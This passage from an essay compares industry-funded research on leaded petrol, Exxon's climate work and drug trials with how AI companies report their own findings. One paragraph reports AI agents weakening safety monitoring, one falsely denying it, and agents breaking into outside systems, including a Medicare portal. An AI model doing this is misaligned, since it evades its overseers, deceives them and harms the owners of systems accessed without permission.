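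The tobacco comparison is also hard to apply to AI. Barnes and Bero could measure the funding effect because everyone knew which answer the sponsors wanted. People disagree about whether a paper predicting an AI catastrophe helps or hurts the companies, so counting such papers by funding source would not show whether funding affected their findings. Companies do have a preferred answer to narrower questions, such as whether a particular model gives dangerous advice to teenagers or whether its safeguards fail under a simple attack. Warnings about superintelligence reveal little about how a company will treat an unwelcome answer to one of these questions. Philip Morris hired DeNoble to help make a safer cigarette and approved his paper for publication, then made him withdraw it six months later.

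## Leaded petrol and climate change: fuel companies that held the evidence first

The tobacco companies never controlled the evidence on lung cancer, but the makers of leaded petrol came much closer to controlling the evidence on their product. For about forty years they paid for most of the research on its safety, and one laboratory did most of that research. Exxon, whose scientists studied global warming from the late 1970s, had no such monopoly and published much of what it learned. But Exxon and Mobil, which merged in 1999, told the public something different from what Exxon's scientists had found.

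### Kehoe's laboratory and the burden of proof

In 1921 General Motors discovered that a little tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped engines from knocking, a fault in how fuel burns. The new petrol went on sale in 1923 as Ethyl, with no mention of lead on the label. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) reports that at least 13 workers died and more than 300 became psychotic in the three factories that made the additive. Some tried to brush imaginary insects off their arms, and workers called the place where they made the compound the House of Butterflies.

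General Motors hired Robert Kehoe, a young doctor who taught at the University of Cincinnati, to investigate. According to *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998), the lead industry built and equipped a laboratory for him at the university, financed most of his research and paid all but one dollar of his annual salary. Kehoe was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which owned the patents. He was open about the arrangement, and in 1966 he told a Senate subcommittee that his laboratory, funded by the manufacturers, had done most of the research on lead in the general population.

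The companies suspended sales in May 1925, and the US Surgeon General called a conference. Everyone there agreed that the factories had to become safer, but they disagreed about exhaust fumes, which experts from Yale, Harvard and Columbia feared would slowly poison the public. These experts had little evidence, because most of the data came from the companies or from company-sponsored studies at the US Bureau of Mines.

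Kehoe said the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone could show that it was an actual hazard, but that nobody should throw away something so useful "on the basis of opinion". A New York hospital doctor suggested the opposite rule, that the companies should withhold the fuel until someone had shown conclusively that it was not poisonous, but this was not adopted.

Kehoe's rule had some merit, since no experiment can prove that a substance never harms anyone, and a government that insisted on such proof would have to ban almost everything. But the rule left the public to bear the risk while the research went on. Alan Loeb, whose work Nriagu draws on, reasoned that the companies would keep selling whether or not the fumes were harmful. They would be right to do so if the fumes were harmless, but if not, the public would be harmed until someone proved the danger, which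 could take decades. Critics also needed data to meet Kehoe's standard, and the companies funded nearly all of the research that produced it.

The conference asked for an independent study, which the government paid for. In January 1926 a committee of seven experts reported that there were at present "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol. They also warned that conditions could become very different if its use spread, and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic disease. They wanted the investigation to continue, but the Public Health Service refused to fund it and took Kehoe's advice to leave further studies to the industry. The press widely reported that leaded petrol had been found safe. By the early 1970s, more than 270,000 tons of lead went into American petrol each year.

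### How Kehoe found that lead was natural

Kehoe's most important scientific claim was that lead is a normal part of the human body. He had found it in the blood of workers at the Dayton factory who did not handle tetraethyl lead, and he took their levels as normal. Critics replied that these people still worked in a contaminated factory. Kehoe then went to a village outside Mexico City and found lead in the villagers, but he also found it in the pottery they cooked in and ate from. The villagers were therefore no better as a comparison group than the factory workers, but Kehoe dismissed the problem.

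He made two more claims to support the idea that ordinary exposure was safe. He concluded from experiments on volunteers that the body usually reaches a balance, excreting as much lead as it takes in. He also believed that poisoning began only above a threshold, which for young children he put at 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, about five times the average level in American children in 1978. He estimated that people could safely breathe air with 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre.

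Kehoe did find lead wherever he looked, so he did not need to invent data for any of this. But he had no uncontaminated people to compare with, and his reagents, instruments and laboratory air all contained lead.

### Patterson's measurements

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject by accident while measuring lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth. He kept finding much more lead in his samples than theory predicted. To get rid of the contamination, he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals, where everyone wore gowns and masks. He could then measure traces of lead that contamination would have hidden in other laboratories. He tested tuna from deep in the Pacific, mummies from before the Iron Age and datable layers of Greenland ice.

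In a 1965 paper in the *Archives of Environmental Health*, Patterson distinguished the typical amount of lead in modern Americans from the natural amount, meaning what people would have had before anyone mined and smelted the metal. Kehoe had called both "normal". Using a geochemical argument, Patterson estimated that the typical amount was about 100 times the natural one. He put the natural level of lead in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre. City air contained more than 1 microgram, over 2,000 times the natural level, and the level Kehoe considered safe was 200,000 times the natural level. Caltech's *Getting the Lead Out* quotes Patterson's conclusion that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult".

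In 1965 Patterson refuted the claim that typical lead levels were natural, which had been Kehoe's main reason for thinking them harmless. Patterson's data showed how much lead people had absorbed, but not that it harmed them. He argued that the body responds to a poison by degrees, so there was no reason to expect all effects to stop at Kehoe's threshold. This was sensible but still largely an inference. Researchers who later studied children found effects on their psychological performance at lower and lower levels of lead.

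The journal had asked Kehoe to review the paper, and he recommended publishing it so that Patterson would expose his own faults. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the field. The two men testified a week apart before Senator Edmund Muskie's subcommittee in June 1966. Kehoe told Muskie that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive", and said that lead in Cincinnati's air had not increased despite the growth in traffic. Needleman points out that the early samples had come disproportionately from industrial sites, which could explain the apparent decline. When Muskie asked Patterson whether it was logical to distinguish between natural and typical levels, he answered, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead." Patterson also cited National Air Sampling Network figures showing that lead in Cincinnati's air had gone up.

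In response to Patterson's work on lead, people from the Ethyl Corporation visited him and, in his words, tried to "buy me out through research support". He responded with a lecture on how future scientists would show that the company was poisoning people. Afterwards he lost a long-standing contract with the Public Health Service and a large one with the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. He told Needleman in a 1992 letter that some of Caltech's trustees had tried to get him fired. Needleman and Nriagu both admired Patterson, and the sequence of events does not prove why he lost the contracts. But he was not fully independent either, because the oil industry had been one of his funders until he criticised leaded petrol.

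Patterson's opponents also kept some influence. In 1970 the Environmental Protection Agency paid the National Academy of Sciences for a study of airborne lead. The academy left Patterson and three other experienced critics off the committee, made Kehoe a consultant, and had a DuPont scientist write the sections on adult health and lead additives. The committee found no conclusive evidence that air with less than 2 micrograms of lead per cubic metre raised blood lead levels. Patterson joined the academy's next committee, which reported in 1980, and insisted on his own chapter when the other members would not go as far as he wanted. As lead came out of petrol, the average blood lead level in American children fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 by the late 1990s.

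### How accurate Exxon's projections were

Exxon's scientists and managers were discussing global warming in internal documents by 1977. A 1982 briefing for management, which the company marked proprietary, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere could warm the Earth by 1.3 to 3.1°C. It mentioned that melting Antarctic ice might raise the sea by about five metres and flood Florida and Washington. It also said there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the Earth was warming.

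In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes reviewed 32 internal ExxonMobil documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by the company's scientists. They found 16 temperature projections in 12 documents from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists produced 12 of the projections with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

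The researchers first compared each projected rate of warming with the warming later measured. They counted a projection as accurate if the two differed by no more than the statistical uncertainty, and 10 of the 16 passed. Wide error bars make this test easier to pass, so it slightly favors vague projections.

A model can also get the warming wrong because its makers guessed wrongly how much carbon dioxide people would emit. To allow for this, Supran and colleagues calculated how much each model would warm the Earth for a doubling of carbon dioxide:

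*implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × ΔT ÷ ΔF*

Here ΔT is the temperature change and ΔF is the extra heating caused by human activity, in watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts. A rise from 340 to 410 parts per million adds about 1 watt, so a model that projects 0.5°C of warming from that rise implies about 1.8°C per doubling. On this measure, 12 of the 16 projections matched the observations. The headline range of 63% to 83% covers both tests and two ways of counting projections that came from the same graph.

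Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no temperature change. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one no better than the no-change forecast scores zero. The company's 16 projections averaged 67%, and the 12 that its own scientists modelled averaged 72%. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. The earliest Exxon projection, from 1977, scored poorly because it overestimated the warming, but the one in the 1982 briefing scored 82%.

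On average, Exxon's documents projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, the same, within uncertainty, as 18 academic and government projections from 1970 to 2007. The company's climate science was therefore good, but Exxon was not secretly ahead of everyone else. It also disclosed some of its findings. Five of the 12 documents with projections were peer-reviewed publications, and some of the modelling appeared in a US Department of Energy report in 1985. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they include Exxon among the companies that chose not to disclose their findings.

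ExxonMobil makes a similar point in its defence. Its spokesman Todd Spitler told Scientific American that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that it had produced nearly 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer reviewed. Supran and colleagues' results support him on this. But in 1999 Lee Raymond, then the chief executive, said that climate projections came from "completely unproven climate models, or more often, sheer speculation", a remark that Fortune (2023) quotes from the study. The company's own scientists had been using such models for about two decades and had predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000. In 2000 the company said that science could not yet confirm any significant warming from fossil fuels.

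### Papers and advertisements

Raymond's remarks could have been exceptional, so a fair comparison needs a larger sample. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) classified 187 documents by their position on whether global warming was real and caused by people. It compared ExxonMobil's papers and internal documents with its "advertorials" in *The New York Times*, which were paid advertisements in the style of opinion pieces.

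| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Internal | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81%) expressed only doubt. Nine of these appeared in 1997, the year governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on emissions. In one of them, Mobil called the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". In a 2000 advertorial, ExxonMobil used a graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin, the oceanographer whose data the graph used, called this "very misleading", because one stretch of ocean does not represent the planet.

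Supran and Oreskes disregarded doubts that the Earth was warming in documents from 1990 or earlier, and doubts that people were the cause in documents from 1995 or earlier, because they considered such doubts reasonable until the UN's climate panel had reached those conclusions. This choice greatly affects the figure for the internal documents, nearly all of which date from before 1990. Without it, only 3 of the 18 internal documents simply acknowledged human-caused warming, while 11 both acknowledged and doubted it and 4 only doubted it. The 80% figure therefore overstates how certain the private view was. Even without the adjustment, though, 14 of the 18 internal documents (78%) at least partly acknowledged human-caused warming, compared with 5 of the 26 advertorials (19%).

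### ExxonMobil's reply and Neuendorf's critique

ExxonMobil hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a professor of communication at Cleveland State University, to review Supran and Oreskes's study, and filed her report in a Texas court in 2018. According to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*, she argued that people who classify documents should not know what the researchers hope to find. Supran and Oreskes had classified the documents themselves, and Oreskes had already tweeted in 2015 that "of course" Exxon had misled the public. Neuendorf also objected that they had treated Exxon and Mobil as one company and had no data on what the public believed.

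Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, repeated some of these criticisms in the journal that had published the study. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* reports that he also objected to the choice of advertorials. Supran and Oreskes had used a collection compiled by Greenpeace, which campaigns against the company. Swarup said the collection covered only a tiny share of Mobil's advertisements.

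The objection about the sample was reasonable and testable. In a 2020 addendum, Supran and Oreskes searched the newspaper's archive and found 1,448 documents, most of which had nothing to do with climate change. For the original period, 1989 to 2004, the share expressing only doubt was 72% (28 of 39), down from 81% in the original sample. Across all years it was 51%, while 38% acknowledged human-caused warming. The larger sample weakened the result somewhat, but the contrast with the company's research remained.

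Neuendorf and Swarup were right that the two companies needed separating. Most of the internal documents came from Exxon and most of the early advertorials came from Mobil, so the original comparison was partly between one company's private views and another's public ones. In their *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020), Supran and Oreskes cited a 1983 Mobil report that discussed warming of 1.7 to 3.3°C if carbon dioxide doubled, and warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. But the report also stressed how uncertain the science was. Better evidence against Mobil is that in 1995 it co-wrote an industry group's primer that rejected climate sceptics' arguments, yet in 1997 it ran advertisements promoting doubt. After the merger, ExxonMobil continued to promote doubt under its own name.

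The objection to the coders is harder to dismiss. Supran and Oreskes each classified a sample of 36 documents separately and agreed on the overall position of 89% of them, but two people with the same bias can agree. They did publish quotations for every document, so readers can check their decisions. Neuendorf was also right that the study could not measure the effect on the public. The study shows that the companies published misleading statements, but finding out how many people believed them would require a survey.

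Both sides had interests in the outcome. Supran and Oreskes took money from the Rockefeller Family Fund for the original study and have advised on some of the lawsuits against oil companies. In their reply, they complained that Swarup had said ExxonMobil requested Neuendorf's review but not that the company paid for it. Neuendorf's report disclosed the payment, as the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change* points out.

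### Fossil-fuel money in universities

Some of ExxonMobil's advertorials acknowledged climate change. One from 2003 carried Stanford University's seal and the signature of the Stanford professor who ran a research programme funded by the company. It correctly stated that the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had increased by a third, and it also associated the company's name with Stanford's.

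The same benefit attracted other companies. BP gave Princeton's Carbon Mitigation Initiative between $2.1 million and $2.6 million from 2012 to 2017. In a 2017 memo, a public relations firm described the partnership as "authenticating BP's commitment to low carbon", according to a Common Dreams report on a 2024 review of research into the industry's links with universities. The review also discusses a 2011 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's energy programme, in which researchers with links to the industry concluded that natural gas could be a "bridge" to cleaner energy. This became the Obama administration's policy, and the study's lead author, Ernest Moniz, became energy secretary in 2013. Gas emits less carbon dioxide than coal when burned, so independent researchers could have reached the same conclusion. The reviewers found only 14 peer-reviewed papers from two decades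 on the industry's links with universities.

A 2026 study in the journal *Climatic Change* compared American and British news coverage of fossil-fuel funding with 39 university policies on conflicts of interest. CAAD's *A Billion Little Lies* (2026), a campaign group's summary of the study, puts the industry's payments to universities at more than $1 billion since 2010. Journalists wrote about how the money could affect climate research and public debate, while the policies dealt mainly with administrative procedures. Only three of the 39 mentioned the fossil-fuel industry, which is weak evidence on its own because a general policy need not name any industry. The researchers suggest that universities could ban the funding. Because a ban would meet resistance, they recommend common rules across universities that would also cover charities whose wealth comes from fossil fuels.

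Counting policies cannot show whether the money changed anyone's results. That would require a comparison like the one Barnes and Bero made for passive smoking, but this is difficult because universities keep many of their funding contracts secret.

### Whether AI companies say what their researchers find

ExxonMobil's long list of papers was genuine, so counting publications would not have revealed the conflict between its research and its public statements. A better test is whether a company's public statements match its own researchers' findings. Outsiders could make part of this comparison for Exxon by reading its papers and advertisements, but they have often needed a leak to do the same for technology companies.

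In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research from Facebook, now Meta, including work on how Instagram affected teenagers' mental health. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a slide from 2019 said, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body image problems, and that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, teenage girls who struggled with them more often said that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. Surveys like this cannot establish cause. But before the leak, in March 2021, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told Congress that research showed social apps could benefit mental health when people used them to connect with others. He did not mention the finding on body image, the one problem of the 12 on which Meta's survey was unfavourable.

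The evidence about OpenAI is weaker. In December 2025 *Wired* reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, and that people close to the team said the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. One of those who left, the economist Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm of the company. OpenAI said it had expanded the scope of the team's work. Nobody has produced a suppressed paper, so there is no finding to compare with OpenAI's public statements, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said publicly that AI will eliminate some kinds of jobs. The dispute is therefore about possible selective reporting. To settle it, outsiders would need a list of the projects the team started, including unpublished ones.

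OpenAI and Anthropic did much better in 2026 at reporting failures of their own models. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents besides the break-in at Hugging Face, according to *Fortune*. ABC News reported that in two recent cases, agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. Anthropic eventually disclosed four break-ins, all during security tests. It could have blamed the setup, because someone had connected the tests to the internet by mistake and the models' instructions described everything as a simulation. Instead, in its September assessment, it judged that the models had behaved recklessly and ignored evidence that the systems were real.

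Exxon's scientists published their findings in journals while the company's advertisements contradicted them. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, published these incidents in their own names, though not always quickly. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and *Information Age* reported that the government did not hear about it until September.

A company that keeps quiet about a break-in also risks exposure, because the victims may notice it, as Hugging Face did. Anthropic's disclosures are more impressive because its first three victims had noticed nothing. Outsiders have no similar way to detect a company's study of lost jobs or unhappy teenagers, so if the company decided not to publish it, they would probably learn of it only from an employee, as they did at Meta.

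## Pharmaceuticals: companies test their own products under rules

Drug companies have the same reason as Meta or Philip Morris to withhold an unwelcome study, but in most countries they cannot sell a new drug until a government regulator has examined their evidence. Leaded petrol stayed on sale because Robert Kehoe persuaded officials that its critics had to prove it harmful. Drug law instead requires the seller to show that the product works and is acceptably safe. But the companies still run the tests themselves, and for a long time they could largely choose which results doctors read about.

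### How a company tests a drug

After animal tests, a company tries a new drug on people in three phases. Phase 1 trials test for dangerous effects and a tolerable dose in a small group. Phase 2 trials give the first indication of whether the drug works, and the larger phase 3 trials are meant to establish whether it does. In a typical phase 3 trial, patients receive the drug or a placebo at random, and neither they nor their doctors know which.

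Before a trial starts, the company writes a protocol that fixes the method of analysis and the primary outcome, the one result used to judge whether the trial succeeded. For an antidepressant, this outcome might be the average change in patients' scores on a depression questionnaire.

The company usually designs the trial, supplies the drug and pays hospitals or contractors to recruit patients. Academic doctors often sign the resulting paper, usually alongside authors from industry. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-funded trials. At least one author had an industry affiliation in 329 of them, and only industry analysts handled the statistics in 123.

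The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sees far more than a journal's readers do. Turner, Matthews and colleagues explain in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008) that companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in an application, and submit the protocol in advance. They must then report the results using the methods they specified and provide the raw data, so that the FDA's statisticians can check the analysis. A company therefore cannot choose a new primary outcome for its FDA application after seeing the results for the original one.

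Companies pay for these trials because the law requires anyone who wants to sell a drug to provide evidence, and because a patent lets them recover the cost. If governments paid instead, taxpayers would be paying to test private products, many of which fail. Devji and Busse (2017) report in *Cochrane in CORR®: Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* that industry funds six times as many trials as the US federal government.

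### Biased results from well-run trials

The best summary of the funding effect in medicine is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

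| Measure | Risk ratio, company-funded against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

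A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50% of independent trials favoured a drug, about 64% of company-funded trials would. This difference is much smaller than the sevenfold one in Barnes and Bero's study of passive smoking, but they counted review articles, whose authors have much more freedom in their conclusions than people running a trial. The review describes the results on harms as "similar", but the interval is so wide that company-funded trials could be much better or much worse at finding side effects.

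By the usual measures, the company trials were at least as good as the others. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how the trials assigned patients to groups, kept track of them or reported outcomes, and the company trials did better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors unaware of who is getting the drug.

The usual measures check whether a trial answered its question properly, but a company can run a trial that does so and still choose a question likely to help its drug. It can compare the drug with a placebo instead of the best existing treatment, or with a rival drug at too low a dose. It can measure something that is quick and easy to change, such as blood pressure, when patients care about avoiding a stroke. Medical Xpress (2017) lists other opportunities the reviewers had in mind, including the analysis, selective reporting of favourable results and "spin" in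 the conclusions. The last row of the table is evidence of spin, because the conclusions of company-funded studies matched their results less often than those of other studies.

Part of the effect may also have an innocent explanation, since companies have every reason to drop weak drugs early, and the ones that reach large trials may therefore be better than average. Lundh and colleagues say that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but a comparison of this kind cannot establish cause. They also found no difference in selective reporting, which is odd. However, omitted outcomes are hard to detect from the published paper alone, and unpublished trials cannot be assessed at all.

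### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Turner and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from the FDA's files. They took all the short-term placebo-controlled trials that tested approved doses of 12 antidepressants the agency approved between 1987 and 2004. There were 74 trials with 12,564 patients. They then searched for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer if they found none.

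| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. Journals published 51 of the trials, and 48 of those appeared positive, or 94%. Most of the unpublished trials had failed, and leaving them out would by itself have raised the success rate to 73% (37 of 51). Presenting 11 unsuccessful trials as successes raised it to 94%.

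In each of those 11 trials, the drug did not do significantly better than the placebo on the primary outcome. Nine of the articles omitted that result, and two gave it less prominence than a result that looked better. A reader without the protocol would have had no reason to think anything had changed.

The journal articles also made the drugs look stronger than they were. Turner and colleagues measured this with an effect size, the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. The FDA's figures for the published trials alone average 0.37, so missing trials account for about 0.06 of the inflation and the way the articles reported results for about 0.04. The drugs beat placebo on average even in the complete data, but by less than the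 journals had led doctors to believe.

Turner and colleagues could not tell why the 22 failed trials went unpublished. Companies may not have submitted them, or journals may have rejected them, since editors also prefer positive results. Leaving the trials unpublished involved no false statement, and the companies had shown them to the FDA, but the FDA's reviews were hard for doctors to find. For the eight older drugs, Turner's team used paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests.

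### Heart-rhythm drugs and industrial selection

Selective reporting distorts the results of completed studies. A company can also use industrial selection to influence which studies researchers do. Holman and Bruner developed this idea in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), drawing on the history of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats.

In the late 1970s, many cardiologists thought suppressing these irregular beats would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard had proposed the idea, but he warned that the drugs could make the problem worse and that most patients needed no treatment. His group judged drugs by whether patients died, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle were more optimistic and measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Suppression was a surrogate endpoint, an easily measured result used in place of the one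 that matters.

Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the FDA should evaluate the drugs, where one speaker said measuring deaths was unreasonably expensive. Company-funded researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels. By the mid-1980s, scientists without industry funding were using the surrogate endpoint too.

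The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which reported in 1989, finally counted deaths and found that patients who took the drugs were much more likely to die than those who took a placebo. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands. Many industry-funded researchers helped lead CAST, which suggests that they had honestly believed in the drugs. Morganroth's methods also stayed the same after companies began to fund him.

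By choosing which laboratories to fund, companies can make a method more common without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 5 of 20 laboratories use a method that favours a drug. Companies fund those five, whose students set up their own laboratories, and the group doubles three times, to 40. If the number of other laboratories stays at 15, the favourable method's share rises from 25% to 73% (40 of 55).

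Holman and Bruner's simulation adds evidence and learning. Twenty researchers choose between giving no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, and a drug that succeeds 45% of the time. They share results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, as in the tobacco model, but each has their own way of measuring success, and some methods make the drug look better than it is. From time to time a researcher leaves, and the replacement learns a method from one of the others:

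*chance of learning from a given researcher = that researcher's trials ÷ everyone's trials*

Each researcher starts with between 50 and 100 trials per round. A company then pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look good enough. An extra 100 trials would take a researcher from 75 to 175 and make them more than twice as likely to train the newcomer. The more the company spent, the less often the community reached the right answer. If everyone measured success the same way, the company had nobody to select and its money made no difference.

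Public funding made matters worse when it rewarded productivity. In the simulation, a public agency supported anyone who ran more than 75 trials. A researcher with 60 trials of their own and 20 funded by a company would qualify, while an independent researcher with 70 would not. The community did much better when the agency ignored company-funded trials in deciding whom to support.

The simulation cannot show how much industrial selection contributed to the heart-drug disaster, because researchers also faced ordinary pressure from companies. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. This gave any colleague who heard about it a reason not to look for the same side effects.

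### Vioxx and Nancy Olivieri

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 patients, those on Vioxx had fewer serious stomach problems than those on an older painkiller, naproxen, but more heart attacks. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in 2000. The paper suggested that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, but the trial had no placebo group, so nobody could check this. The paper also left out three heart attacks among the Vioxx patients. When the journal's editors objected in 2005, Merck replied that these had happened after the cut-off date for heart problems, which was a month earlier than the cut-off for stomach problems.

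The FDA had the fuller figures by 2001 but left Vioxx on sale with a stronger warning. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after another of its own trials found that patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks and strokes at about twice the rate of those taking a placebo. The FDA's access to Merck's data had kept the company from hiding the earlier figures from the agency, but it could not provide results from a trial that was still unfinished.

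Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from the body, in trials partly funded by its manufacturer, Apotex. In 1996 she concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients and wanted to warn them. Apotex disagreed, stopped the trials and threatened to sue her under a confidentiality agreement. She told her patients anyway, and later reported that the drug might damage the liver. The University of Toronto, where she taught, was discussing a large donation from Apotex at the time.

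An inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers supported Olivieri in 2001. Other scientists continued to dispute her findings, and regulators in Europe and the United States eventually approved deferiprone, but her right to warn patients did not depend on whether she was correct. Devji and Busse say that publication agreements limiting academics' independence are common, so a university post alone did not make a researcher independent.

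### Whether the remedies worked

A public register of trials is the most direct answer to the missing antidepressant studies. If companies have to list a trial before it begins, others can notice if the results don't appear. The US government opened such a register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that researchers had registered in advance. The next year, the registration rate rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required sponsors to post basic results.

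In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the earlier study for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Half of the 30 trials were positive, as before, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, journals reported seven (47%) as unsuccessful, up from 11% for the older drugs. The journals overstated the average effect by 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs. The overstatement disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but excluding the other doses also removed some of the least successful results.

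The remaining eight trials each tested one of the two drugs approved first. Companies had not published six of them. The other two, of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a combined paper that handled patients who dropped out differently. This method produced a significant result, whereas a combined analysis of the FDA's reported figures did not. Every failed trial of the two drugs approved in 2013 appeared in a journal as a failure.

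The researchers' list of 30 trials gives a registry number for 22, and the results of all 22 were published in a journal in some form. Of the eight trials with no number, six remained unpublished. This fits the idea that registration makes a trial harder to hide. But five of those six tested a single drug, vilazodone, and lawsuits and bad publicity were changing companies' behaviour in the same years.

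Enforcement of the 2007 law has been weak. Turner and colleagues reported in 2022 that the government had left more than $5 billion in accrued fines for missing results uncollected. Many journals also continued to publish trials that researchers had registered late or not at all. The journal editors' threat seems to have worked quickly because researchers wanted to publish, but it weakened when journals made exceptions.

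Access to raw data has improved less outside the regulator. Of the 409 heavily cited company-funded trials, 359 had a full protocol available, but only five had data available. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of the trials with an available protocol and 84% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Heavily cited trials tend to be successes anyway, so this does not show that open protocols are useless. Readers can use them to check whether the company changed its primary outcome, though open protocols do not make the company choose a harder comparison.

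These remedies all depend on a trustworthy regulator, and critics doubt that the FDA can be trusted. Since 1992, companies have paid it fees to review their applications, and these fees now fund most of its work on human drugs. In return, the FDA works to deadlines. Critics worry about regulatory capture, because an agency that depends on companies' money may come to treat them as customers.

The antidepressant studies give limited evidence on whether fees affect FDA reviewers' judgment. Reviewers judged about half the trials unsuccessful for both older and newer drugs, so fees did not stop them from recognising failures. But the agency approved most of the older drugs after the fees began in 1992, so the studies provide no comparison of its judgment before and after that change.

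The leniency could instead lie in the approval standard. The FDA has usually asked for two positive trials, a convention older than the fees, and it approved vilazodone with two positive trials out of seven. Under the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of beating a placebo in any one trial. Its chance of doing so at least twice is 1 in 1,600 if the company runs two trials, but about 1 in 83 if it runs seven. Vilazodone's average effect size was 0.16 in the FDA's data and 0.28 in the journals. The FDA at least knew about the other five trials and could judge whether they mattered.

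### Selective reporting of AI tests

An AI company decides which tests to run on its own model and which results to put in its system card, the report it publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that companies rarely tested their models both before and after adding safeguards. A test without safeguards shows what someone could get from the model by defeating them, and a test with safeguards shows what an ordinary user would get. Reporting only tests with safeguards could make a dangerous model look harmless, while reporting only tests without them could make a well-protected model look dangerous. Bowen and colleagues also found that methods varied between companies and that results were often too vague to inform policy.

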